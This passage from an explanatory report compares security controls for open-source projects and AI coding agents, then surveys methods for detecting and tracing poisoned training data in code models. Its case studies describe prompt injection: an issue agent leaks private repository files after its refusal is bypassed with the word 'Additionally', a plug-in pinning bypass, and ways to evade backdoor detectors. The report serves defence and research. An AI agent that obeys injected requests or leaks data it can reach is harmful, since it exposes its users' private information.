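4. Two trusted people agree to every change on a protected branch.

Level 4 is stricter than an ordinary required review because two trusted people have to approve a change if its author isn't a trusted person. The thief's new account therefore no longer helps. Ines's rename would also need two approvals, but if each reviewer independently had a 2% chance of objecting to it (an invented figure), it would still get through 96% of the time.

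The xz attack might have succeeded even under level 4. The project's second trusted person was Jia Tan, and Collin would have had to approve binary test files that nobody could read. The altered build script was never in the repository, so commit rules couldn't have covered it.

### Keeping strangers' input away from releases

The Cline compromise and the TanStack attack both exploited a cache that a release workflow shared with a less trusted workflow. A workflow that runs strangers' code or reads their text should therefore hold no publishing credentials, and a release workflow should not load anything that such a workflow could have saved.

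For Larder, this would also mean taking the release password off Tomas's laptop. A GitHub workflow could publish new versions with a short-lived token after a second maintainer approves. An agent on the laptop that obeys Ines's instructions would then have no password to send her. This doesn't help with the certificate flaw, because the workflow would publish Tomas's function along with everything else.

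In June 2026 GitHub began a public preview of rules that control how workflows start. Previously, GitHub ran a workflow according to the workflow file in the commit that triggered it, so an attacker with access to the repository could edit the file to run malicious code. Administrators can now set two kinds of rule, which GitHub checks before each run:

- Actor rules list the people, roles and apps that may start workflows. A project can let someone push commits without letting them run anything, although write access normally allows both.
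- Event rules list what may start a workflow, such as a push or a new pull request.

A trial mode shows which runs a rule would have blocked, so a project can find problems before it enforces the rule.

Projects can use an event rule to ban `pull_request_target`, an event that lets a stranger's pull request start a workflow in the context of the main project. Such a ban would probably have stopped the TanStack attack before any malicious code ran. An actor rule could have protected Cline, but it would also have blocked the strangers whose issues the workflow was meant to answer. Neither rule covers outside build services like the one that exposed Amazon Q's token.

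Ines doesn't need to start a workflow. Her trigger takes effect when Tomas asks his assistant for help.

### Limiting what an agent's commands can reach

A sandbox limits the damage when an agent runs a bad command. On 7 October 2026, GitHub (2026) released one for Copilot on developers' own computers. Developers can choose which folders the agent's commands may read or change, and whether those commands may use the internet or the developer's GitHub login. Organisations can make the sandbox compulsory. The sandbox can hide the file that holds a password or block the connection if Ines's text leads Tomas's agent to run a command that steals the password, but it has no effect on a function that lacks a certificate check.

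GitHub uses a stricter design for agents on its build machines. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, maintainers describe a job in plain English, such as sorting new issues, and a coding agent carries it out. According to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, the product left its preview stage on 28 October 2026 and is available on free and paid plans. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes how a job runs:

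1. The agent works in a container, with permission to read the repository but not to change it. A firewall lets it connect only to approved internet addresses.
2. When the agent tries to post a comment or open a pull request, the system saves the request for later.
3. Another AI agent, which can't write to the repository either, checks the saved requests for leaked passwords and malicious code. The workflow stops if it finds any.
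4. Separate jobs, each with narrow write permissions, carry out the requests that remain.

Even an agent under an attacker's complete control therefore can't change the repository directly. But this protection depends on how maintainers set up each workflow. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that it doesn't cover write permissions that maintainers grant directly or jobs they add themselves. Many coding agents fail inside a fully isolated container, so GitHub offers a looser mode in which the agent can read and write the build machine's home folder.

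### How integrity filtering works

Besides restricting what an agent can do, GitHub Agentic Workflows can restrict what it reads through integrity filtering, which filters items by their author and history. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains why GitHub doesn't rely on searching for suspicious text. Attackers can rephrase an instruction or split it between several fields, and a search strict enough to catch them would block too much legitimate text.

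Maintainers choose a minimum integrity level for each workflow. When the agent requests an issue, comment, pull request or commit from GitHub, a gateway between the two works out the item's level and removes the item if the level is too low. The model never receives it, and a log records the removal. GitHub gives these levels in its documentation, from highest to lowest:

| Level | What qualifies |
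|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and all commits in the main branch's history, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Anything by an owner, member or collaborator; pull requests in a public repository that don't come from a fork; everything in a private repository; items by trusted bots |
| `unapproved` | Items by past contributors and by people making their first contribution to the project |
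| `none` | Items by complete newcomers and people with no connection to the project |
| `blocked` | Anything by an account that the maintainers have blocked |

A workflow receives items at its threshold level and above. One set to `approved` receives `approved` and `merged` items, and one set to `none` receives everything except items from blocked accounts.

Maintainers can adjust the level of a particular person or item. They can list trusted users, whose items then count as at least `approved`, or label a stranger's issue to give it the same level. A different label lowers an item to `none`, whoever wrote it. Projects can also let maintainers raise or lower an item's level with an emoji, such as a thumbs-up. Disapproval overrides approval, and blocking an account overrides everything else.

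In public repositories, the minimum level is `approved` by default, but maintainers can change it. Private repositories have no filter by default, so an agent there can receive anything it has access to.

The name `approved` is misleading, because nobody has to approve the item. If Larder has made Ines a collaborator, her comments get that level as soon as she posts them, even if she is allowed to change only one file. Her pull request also gets that level before anyone has reviewed it if she works on a branch in Larder's own repository instead of a fork. The default filter therefore protects Larder's agents much better from strangers than from its own low-trust contributors.

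An outsider's level also rises once a project accepts one of their commits. Later comments by the AI agent Kai Gritun would be `unapproved` rather than `none` in the projects that merged its commits. They would still fail the default threshold but pass the lower one that GitHub suggests for sorting community issues.

The filter rests on a security model called decentralised information flow control. Every item and every agent carries a set of secrecy tags, S, which record where information came from, and a set of integrity tags, I, which record how far to trust it. An agent may read an item only if

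S(item) ⊆ S(agent) and I(item) ⊇ I_min(agent)

To read an item, the agent must be allowed to see all of the item's sources, and the item must have every integrity tag that the workflow requires. When the agent writes, the rules are reversed so that private information can't reach a public place. According to GitHub Next, Agentic Workflows enforces the integrity rules but so far only tracks secrecy, so integrity filtering can't prevent leaks between repositories.

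#### Files in the repository

GitHub's documentation describes filtering for the agent's GitHub tools and for `gh`, GitHub's command-line program. It doesn't mention files in the checked-out repository, the copy that a workflow puts on the build machine. An agent reads these files from disk without sending a request to GitHub, so they probably bypass the filter.

This matters most when the copy comes from an unmerged pull request. The gateway might remove a stranger's pull request when the agent requests it from GitHub, but the same text is already in a file on the machine. A workflow that needs the filter's protection should check out only the main branch.

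### What happens to a merged rename

Suppose Ines sends her rename from a fork and isn't a collaborator. Until someone merges it, the change is `unapproved`, and Larder's agents don't receive it through GitHub's tools. Once a maintainer merges it, the rename has the highest level GitHub offers, so even the strictest setting lets it through.

The maintainer judged only that the change was harmless to the program, but the label lets agents use the change as guidance for writing new code. If the maintainer missed a danger, every agent that relies on the label will also treat the change as safe.

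GitHub Next recommends the `merged` setting for agents that review or restructure code, reasoning that they will then read only reviewed code. But the setting doesn't require that code was reviewed before it was merged. If a project lets maintainers merge their own work without review, as many small teams seem to do, an agent set to `merged` may receive a lot of code that only its author has read.

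GitHub Next acknowledges that someone can abuse the trust the filter relies on, for example by stealing a maintainer's account. The rename is a harder case because Larder's maintainer is honest and the account is secure. The XOXO attack involves no stolen account either.

A project could give each line its author's trust level and raise that level only after someone has considered how a model might use the line. That would mark Ines's line as less trusted than its neighbours. But much of a typical open-source project comes from occasional contributors, and an agent that ignored all their lines would often misunderstand the code. In its current form, the filter also wouldn't help Tomas, because it applies to agents on GitHub's build machines and not to the assistant in his editor.

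### GitLost

In July 2026 the security company Noma showed how an agent can do harm using only the actions it is allowed to take. Levi's *GitLost* describes a public repository where an agent answered issues. The workflow started when a person or an automatic rule assigned an issue to someone. The agent could post public comments and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

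Levi opened an issue and asked for the contents of README files, one of them in a private repository. The issue looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. The agent fetched the files and posted them in a public comment. Anyone who could open an issue could have made the same request.

The model had safeguards against this. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused the instruction when it appeared alone, but complied when the word "Additionally" preceded it. Noma thinks the word made the instruction look like a continuation of the agent's task.

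Separating the agent from the jobs that write to GitHub didn't prevent the leak, because posting a comment was part of the agent's task. GitHub also disables code tags and removes links to unapproved sites in the text of issues before an agent receives it, but this doesn't block a polite request in plain English, which needs no tags or links.

The default integrity filter should hide a stranger's issue from an agent that fetches it with GitHub's tools. It wouldn't hide the same issue if a collaborator posted it. Addressing the leak itself would take secrecy rules, which are missing.

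Maintainers can prevent the leak described in The Next Web's *'GitLost'* through the workflow's settings, although the article reported that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub hadn't documented it. Expert Insights describes the workflow as having too many permissions, and an agent that answers public issues rarely needs access to private repositories. Noma tested the attack on its own repositories. In InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), Noma advises giving agents only the access they need and limiting what they can publish.

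### Plugin4Shell and pinned code

Code review protects users only if they run the reviewed code. Coding agents can install plug-ins, which add commands and connections to other tools. Red Hat (2026) warns that a plug-in gets all the user's permissions and that, unless users install a fixed version, one malicious commit on its main branch reaches everyone who installs it afterwards.

Plug-in marketplaces try to prevent this by pinning each plug-in to a reviewed commit. They record the commit's hash, a 40-character code that Git calculates from the commit's contents, and the agent installs that commit. In September 2026, Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reported that the security company AIR had found a way around pinning in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. AIR called it Plugin4Shell.

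IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* explains the version that affected Claude Code, Codex and Copilot:

1. A marketplace reviews a plug-in and records the commit's hash.
2. The attacker, who controls the plug-in's repository, creates a branch with that hash as its name. The branch contains malicious code, and the attacker makes it the repository's default branch.
3. The agent asks Git for the hash, and Git loads the branch instead of the commit.
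4. The agent doesn't check which commit it received, and runs the malicious code.

Gemini CLI had a similar fault in how it fetched commits. An agent could prevent both by comparing the hash of the code it loaded with the hash the marketplace recorded, and stopping if they differ.

Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins automatically by default, so malicious code could reach a plug-in installed months earlier without the user doing anything. The attacker could publish a useful plug-in and add the malicious code later, or take over someone else's plug-in. AIR had previously found 925 hijacked "skills", a type of add-on for agents, which had reached 134,000 agents.

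AIR reported the problem to the four companies in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. By September, Microsoft hadn't released a fix for Copilot, and Google had discontinued Gemini CLI without fixing it. GitHub replied that it doesn't allow branch names that look like hashes, but the researchers objected that Copilot can also install plug-ins from other sites, some of which allow such names.

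AIR sells protection for agents. It calls this the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is hard to accept because the Cline compromise came earlier. It also demonstrated the takeovers and the pinning bypass separately. But the fault is simple, and two of the companies fixed it.

Pinning a program to one version may not pin the other packages it depends on. Corelight, a network security company, always ran the same pinned version of a helper program that connects AI assistants to other tools. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that the program ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages in five weeks. The project had pinned those packages in a lockfile, but the tool that installed and started the program didn't use it and chose versions again at each rebuild. When Corelight froze five such programs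 completely, their packages didn't change over the next 457 starts. Frozen packages still have to be updated, though, and one of the five programs already had 40 that were out of date.

GitHub's workflows had a similar problem, since a workflow can call outside code by a name that the code's owner can later point at something else. On 28 October 2026, GitHub (2026) released lockfiles that record the exact commit for each piece of outside code and its dependencies. Administrators can require these files.

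None of this affects the rename, because the commit that a maintainer approved is exactly the one that Tomas's assistant reads.

### Lily: looking for new behaviour

Most of the rules above depend on who made a change or who approved it. Kokkonis and colleagues built a tool, Lily, that instead examines what the changed program does. It uses fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Many projects already fuzz new commits for about ten minutes to look for crashes, and Lily looks for backdoors in the same ten minutes.

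Lily records which types of system call the program makes on each input. A system call is a request to the operating system, for example to open a file, start another program or use the network. The set of types for one input is its profile. Let P_old(x) and P_new(x) be the profiles of the old and new versions on input x, and let R be the inputs saved from earlier rounds of testing. Lily reports a possible backdoor if

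P_new(x) ≠ P_new(r) for every r in R, and P_new(x) ≠ P_old(x)

The new version must do something on this input that it doesn't do on any saved input, and that the old version doesn't do on the same input. An attacker once replaced a release of the file server vsFTPd with a version that gave complete control of the machine to anyone whose username contained ":)". When the fuzzer tries such a name, the program opens a network connection and starts a command shell. No other input causes that combination, and the older release doesn't produce it. Lily then narrowed 1,407 lines of differences between the releases to seven.

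The researchers put backdoors into 13 commits and 50 releases of well-known programs and tested each one 20 times. They also tested 432 legitimate commits and 50 legitimate releases.

| | Runs that detected the backdoor | False alarms in runs on honest versions |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 233 of 260 (90%) | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) |
| Releases | 828 of 1,000 (83%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

Lily caught every backdoored version in at least one of its 20 runs. Forty of the 43 false alarms on releases came from the sound library libsndfile.

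At these rates, a project with 1,000 honest commits and one backdoored commit in a year would get about two false alarms and have a 90% chance of catching the backdoor. That is far fewer false alarms than the 90 in the earlier example of an AI reviewer, although Lily looks for a much narrower problem. The 63 versions contain only 13 different backdoors, of which three come from real attacks and ten are realistic inventions.

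Attackers could also hide code where the fuzzer doesn't reach. Across 337 commits that affected code, the tests covered an average of about 32% of the lines. A backdoor that opens only for someone with a secret key, as in xz, is especially hard to activate with generated input.

An attacker can also evade Lily in a way that resembles a planted trigger. They first commit the condition that will later open the backdoor, without the harmful code. The fuzzer may save inputs that meet this condition, and Lily then treats them as normal when the attacker adds the harmful code. With 100 such inputs among those saved, detection fell to 54% of runs for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode removed the planted inputs and restored the detection rates, but false alarms rose to about 3% for commits and 18% for releases.

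Lily can't detect a change that leaves a program's behaviour intact. After Ines's rename, Larder makes the same system calls as before on every input, so P_new(x) always equals P_old(x) and Lily never raises an alarm, however long the fuzzing runs. Lily would probably also miss the flaw in Tomas's function, because a download without a certificate check makes much the same types of system call as a secure one.

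### The controls compared

The table gives a rough judgement of each control, assuming the project sets it up properly. "Payload only" means the control won't stop the rename but gives someone a chance to catch the faulty code that Tomas's assistant writes later.

| Control | Rename that steers an assistant | Malicious code in a commit | Text that instructs an agent | Attack on build or release workflows | Stolen maintainer account |
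|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person reviews every change | Payload only | Helps | Helps if the text is in a commit | No | Little |
| Named owners for sensitive files | Payload only | Helps | Helps with instruction files | Helps with workflow files | Little |
| Fresh approval after new commits | No | Helps with late additions | Helps with late additions | No | Little |
| Signed commits | No | No | No | No | Little |
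| SLSA source level 4 | Payload only | Helps | Helps if the text is in a commit | No | Helps |
| Separate release credentials and caches | No | No | Limits damage | Helps a lot | Little |
| Rules on starting workflows | No | No | Helps with automatic agents | Helps a lot | Little |
| Sandbox for agents | No | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | No |
| Integrity filtering | No | No | Helps against outsiders | No | No |
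| Pinning, with a check of the loaded code | No | Helps with plug-ins | No | Helps with outside code | Helps with plug-ins |
| Lily | No | Helps with backdoors | No | No | Helps with backdoors |

### What the rules cost volunteers and newcomers

Separate caches, a ban on risky workflow events and a sandbox take some work to set up but little effort afterwards, and a newcomer who sends a bug fix may never notice them. Most projects should start with these rules, even though they don't stop the rename.

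A second review takes time on every change. If Larder's maintainers make 300 changes a year and each review takes ten minutes (both invented figures), the reviews add 50 hours of unpaid work a year. A project with only one maintainer can't follow the rule.

Strict rules can also lead maintainers to trust people too early. If every change needs two trusted people, a tired maintainer has a strong reason to promote the first helpful stranger. Collin was already under pressure to promote someone when Jia Tan gained access to xz.

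Other rules burden newcomers more. They may have to create a signing key before they can correct a spelling mistake, or wait days for an absent file owner to approve the change. If they then fix a small error the reviewer pointed out, they have to wait for approval again. The default integrity filter also hides issues by newcomers and past contributors from a project's agents. Someone reporting a serious bug for the first time would have to wait for a maintainer to notice it, unless the project lowers the filter's threshold and lets its agents read strangers' text.

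Larder could save time by requiring a second review only for code that handles passwords, payments or network connections. Tomas's download function would need one, and a colleague might notice the missing certificate check. Ines's rename probably wouldn't, so it would go through as quickly as before.

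## Can poisoned training data be found, removed or traced?

Larder's rules protect only Larder. If Tomas's model learned from files in other people's projects to skip certificate checks, the company that trained the model is best placed to find those files. It can scan files before training, look for traces of poison in the trained model, or search for the source of a bad suggestion after one appears. Most of these methods work much better on crude attacks than on poisoned code that looks ordinary.

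### Scanning files before training

Static analysis tools search code for known mistakes without running it, and they need only the files. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) used Semgrep for this because it can check snippets that don't form a complete program.

A scanner finds only the payloads it recognises. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the scanner CodeQL missed 53% of the files from the Simple attack, which makes no attempt to hide its insecure code, and 83% of the files in which CodeBreaker had renamed the dangerous library. It found none of the files from Covert, TrojanPuzzle or the two CodeBreaker versions that disguise the library's name more thoroughly. A language model missed 62 to 89% of the files, depending on the attack. These figures are for one payload, the web page built without escaping, and do not include false-alarm rates.

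Scanners also flag honest mistakes, which are common in open-source code. Removing the files that contain them may still help a model write safer code.

Other filters look for the trigger. In *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) found that a syntax check caught every sample with a nonsense word inserted at random, but no sample whose trigger was valid code. They also tried ONION, a method designed for ordinary text that removes one word at a time and measures whether the rest becomes more predictable to a language model. On code, ONION did little better than picking samples at random. Poisoned samples made up 2% of the data and at most 2.8% of what it flagged.

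*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) adapts the idea to code. Its tool, KillBadCode, trains a small language model on a few clean snippets, then uses it to measure how each token affects the naturalness of a set of code samples. It clearly outperformed four other methods across 20 tests. But because it looks for tokens that make code less natural, it may miss a natural-looking name like `SUPPLIER_TEST_URL`.

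Removing duplicates might hinder TrojanPuzzle, but it wouldn't hinder an attacker who plants 20 different files. Li and colleagues also used a language model to write a different trigger for each sample, which left no duplicate triggers to remove.

A developer could instead rewrite all the code in a standard style, but would have to guess which styles matter. Ye and colleagues tested this defence against an attack that used an unusual way of writing loops, with 5% of the data poisoned. A rule that imposed a different form of the same loop cut the attack's success rate from 89% to 7%. A rule about another feature of the code made no difference, and one that happened to impose the attacker's own style raised the rate to 99%.

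Ye and colleagues also had ten language models rewrite poisoned samples. The models disrupted 78 to 100% of the triggers that used odd names or inserted code, but only 48 to 77% of those based on style. Rewriting millions of files this way would be expensive, and removing a trigger may leave the insecure code next to it.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Suppose a developer has a million files, 20 of them poisoned, and a filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean files. It flags about 10,000 clean files. Even if it also catches all 20 poisoned ones, only about one flagged file in 500 is poisoned:

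P(poisoned | flagged) = 20 / (20 + 0.01 × 999,980) ≈ 0.2%

Checking all the flagged files at two minutes each would take about 334 hours. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.002% for half of them to be poisoned.

The developer could delete all the flagged files without reading them. This would remove only 1% of the data, but the loss probably wouldn't be spread evenly. A filter for missing certificate checks mostly flags code that makes web connections, so the model could lose many of its examples of that code.

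For a developer who deletes every flagged file, the poisoned files that the filter misses are the bigger concern. If the filter catches 80% of 20 poisoned files, four remain. That might be too few to affect a model trained on a million files, but the experiments on small training sets give some reason for caution.

### Records of where each file came from

A file's contents don't show who wrote it or whether the same person planted similar code elsewhere. To find that out, a model developer would need to record the repository and commit each file came from. Git can then show who last changed each line. If a dataset keeps only one copy of a file that appears in 50 projects, the record should still list all 50.

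Before training, these records could reveal an account that had recently added similar code to many unrelated projects. Ye and colleagues recommend checking for unusual authors and submissions, but they didn't build or test such a system. An attacker could spread the work over many accounts, and a strict filter would also discard a lot of honest work by newcomers.

The selection rules published in the earlier poisoning studies deal more with popularity, licences and file size than with security. Improta writes that automatically collected code "rarely undergo[es] systematic security validation". This is a general remark about training data, not an audit of particular companies, so it doesn't show how carefully the developer of Tomas's model checked its files.

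### Looking for poison inside the model

A model turns each file it processes into long lists of numbers, called representations. A poisoned file's representation may stand out because the trigger influences it more than the code's function does. Two established methods look for such differences. Both require the training data and access to the model's internals, and the developer has to train a model on the suspect files before checking them.

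Spectral signatures look for the direction in which the representations vary most. Each file gets the score

score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

where R(x) is the file's representation, R̄ is the average over all files and v is that direction. The developer discards the files with the highest scores. Researchers first used this on images. Code varies in more ways, so later versions for code use several directions.

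Activation clustering uses the numbers each file produces in the model's last hidden layer, just before the output. The developer compresses these numbers and uses a program to sort the files into two groups. If the trigger has a strong enough effect, most of the poisoned files end up in the same group.

Ye and colleagues compared both methods with two newer ones. BadActs looks for activity outside the normal range, and DAN measures how far a file's representation is from those of clean files. The table shows the share of poisoned samples each method found, with the share of clean samples it wrongly flagged in brackets. Poisoned samples made up 10% of the training data.

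| Method | CodeT5, inserted dead code | CodeT5, unusual style | StarCoder, inserted dead code | StarCoder, unusual style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 40% (26%) | 16% (23%) | 100% (0%) | 48% (26%) |
| Spectral signatures | 44% (4%) | 19% (4%) | 23% (4%) | 30% (3%) |
| BadActs | 52% (5%) | 17% (4%) | 62% (5%) | 2% (5%) |
| DAN | 73% (4%) | 21% (4%) | 62% (5%) | 3% (5%) |

BadActs and DAN flagged a smaller share of the poisoned samples than of the clean ones when tested against style triggers on StarCoder, so deleting everything they flagged would have slightly increased the proportion of poisoned samples. Activation clustering was perfect in one test and worse than random selection in another, so a developer who tried it on only one model and one attack could badly misjudge it.

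The methods do no better when the attack uses no special trigger. In a dataset of task descriptions paired with Python code, Improta replaced some of the secure code with insecure code that did the same job, leaving the descriptions unchanged. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and Semgrep all failed to detect the poison reliably in tests with three small models. The attacks by Schuster and colleagues, which also need no special trigger, would probably be similarly hard to detect.

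### Removing or inserting parts of the input

A developer can also test which parts of the code have a suspiciously large effect on a model's answers. CodeDetector, built by Li and colleagues, trains a model on the suspect data, then uses the model's gradients to find the tokens that influence its answers most. It inserts each of these tokens into ordinary test samples. If a token lowers the model's performance by at least 30%, CodeDetector treats it as a trigger and flags every training sample that contains it.

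The tests of CodeDetector used small models that detect defects, recognise copied code or repair bugs. It found every poisoned sample for four kinds of trigger, including renamed functions and variables. Its reported precision implies false-alarm rates of about 0.01 to 0.7%. Some false alarms arose because the tool splits a name like `testo_init` into pieces and then flags clean code that contains "init". When a language model had written a different trigger for each sample, CodeDetector found only 41% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the clean ones.

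*Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) describes OSeqL, which looks for triggers in the code given to a trained model and so doesn't need the training data. The tool removes one line at a time and checks how the model's answer and confidence change. If removing a line reverses the answer and changes the confidence unusually strongly, that line may be the trigger.

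OSeqL caught nearly all the triggers, but it also raised false alarms on 55% of clean inputs for defect detection and 75% for recognising copied code. In C, it often flagged a line containing only a curly bracket, because removing the bracket breaks the program. Ignoring those lines cut one model's false-alarm rate from 59% to 27%.

Hussain and colleagues tested only triggers that were single lines of dead code, and only on models that choose between two answers. A renamed setting can appear on many lines, so removing one line may leave the trigger in place.

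### Testing a finished model

A company that buys access to a code model usually can't see its training data or internals. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) introduced CodeScan, a method for detecting poisoning that requires neither. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger either.

The tester chooses a type of vulnerability and collects harmless prompts for code where it could occur. CodeScan adds one possible next token to every prompt, collects the model's completions, then repeats this with other tokens. A poisoned model tends to finish the attacker's payload once it has the first token, whatever the prompt, so CodeScan looks for code with the same structure across many completions, ignoring differences such as variable names. A language model then checks whether that code has the chosen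 vulnerability, because plenty of harmless code is repetitive too.

CodeScan was over 97% accurate, with few false alarms, on 117 models of several sizes, covering four attacks and three types of vulnerability. BAIT, an earlier scanner for general language models, often mistook common coding patterns for payloads. It recovered the payload in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models, even when Yan and colleagues gave it the payload's first token.

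These results are much better than the data filters achieved, but CodeScan has an easier task. It can detect that a model is poisoned but can't identify which files poisoned it, and it only covers vulnerabilities that the tester thought to check. Tomas's employer could test for missing certificate checks and still miss an unfamiliar flaw.

### Retraining on clean data

Training a poisoned model further on clean data may not fix it. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* tested this on three code encoders, models that turn code into numbers for other tasks. The researchers poisoned the encoders and then trained them on clean data for particular tasks. The attack still succeeded 91.62% of the time on average, while ordinary performance fell by only 1.26%.

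The attacker in this study released a poisoned encoder, which Ines can't do by committing a file to Larder. But the result is a warning to anyone who builds on another company's model and checks only their own data. A safer repair is to go back to a version from before the poisoning, remove the bad files and train again, but the developer has to know which files to remove.

### CodeTracer: from a bad suggestion to its source

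Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer for this job. It needs the data used for fine-tuning and one reported failure, consisting of the prompt and the insecure code the model wrote. It doesn't need the trigger, the number of poisoned files or any gradients saved from training. It works in three stages:

1. GPT-4.1 examines the failure and writes a "fingerprint" of the flaw. This describes the type of vulnerability, its usual form, why it's dangerous and how an attacker might disguise it. It also includes the malicious snippet.
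2. UniXcoder, a smaller model, converts the snippet and every function in the training files into lists of numbers. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the most similar functions.
3. GPT-4.1 compares each of these files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

The score in the second stage is

H(c, d) = max sim(f(c), f(dᵢ)), taken over every function dᵢ in file d

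Here c is the malicious snippet, f converts code into a list of numbers, and sim measures how similar two of these lists are. Because a file's score depends only on its closest match, an attacker can't hide a malicious function by putting it in a long file of harmless ones.

#### Results on eight attacks

The tests covered Simple, Covert, TrojanPuzzle, three versions of CodeBreaker, and two attacks first designed for other tasks, BadCode and CodePoisoner. They used the same three payloads and training sets as the earlier comparison of success rates, in which most attacks added 20 files to 80,000 clean ones.

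CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in any test, while ten other tracing methods missed between 17% and 100%. CodeTracer also wrongly flagged 25 to 72 clean files, a false-alarm rate of 0.03 to 0.09%. For the attacks with 20 poisoned files, it flagged an average of 44 clean ones, so only about three in ten flagged files were poisoned, but the list was still short enough for someone to check by hand.

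Removing the files that CodeTracer flagged cut the attacks' success rates from as high as 89% to at most 3%. Tracing one failure took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. With 8 million clean files and the same amount of poison, CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the poisoned files.

The researchers also tried to defeat their own tool, CodeTracer. Padding the malicious functions with unrelated code raised the share of files it missed to 5%. It missed only 2% when they used comments to instruct the AI to ignore the dangerous lines, and the same share when they split the payload among three functions that were each harmless alone.

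#### What CodeTracer can't establish

Tracing poisoned training data can't start until someone reports a bad suggestion. In an experiment by Oh and colleagues, most developers who used the poisoned code-generation tool accepted its code, and people rarely report code that seems to work.

The tests also covered only fine-tuning, on models from the outdated CodeGen family, under the assumption that the attacker hadn't poisoned the data for the earlier, much larger round of training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that someone could submit a fake report to get legitimate code removed, and suggest that a person review the reports.

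A bigger weakness is that CodeTracer finds files with the same flaw as the suggestion, but doesn't test whether those files caused it. In the experiments, the poison was responsible, but in the Larder example the cause is Ines's rename, which was in the model's prompt. If Tomas reported his function, CodeTracer might return legitimate test files that skip certificate checks, and the developer would then investigate the wrong people. Running the same prompt with the old name would be a useful check before accusing anyone.

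### From a file to a contributor

CodeTracer traces poisoned data only as far as the file. If the file comes from a repository that the attacker owns, the developer can drop the whole repository. Suppose instead that it comes from Larder, where Ines had added an insecure example to a file that several people maintain. Dropping Larder would lose years of good code because of a few lines, and a developer who knew only the repository would suspect its maintainers.

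With a record of the commit, the developer could see that Ines added those lines and who approved them. They could then remove the example, warn Larder, and check Ines's other contributions. This last step could reveal poison that CodeTracer would miss, because her other changes might carry a different payload. It would be especially useful against someone who placed one file in each of 20 respected projects, since no single project would look suspicious.

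The name in the record can still be wrong. Someone may have forged it or stolen Ines's account, and a maintainer who reformats a file becomes the last person to change its lines. Even if the name is right, Ines may have copied the example from an old tutorial without realising it was insecure. One bad line is weak evidence of an attack, but the same unusual line from the same account in 20 unrelated projects would be hard to explain as a mistake.
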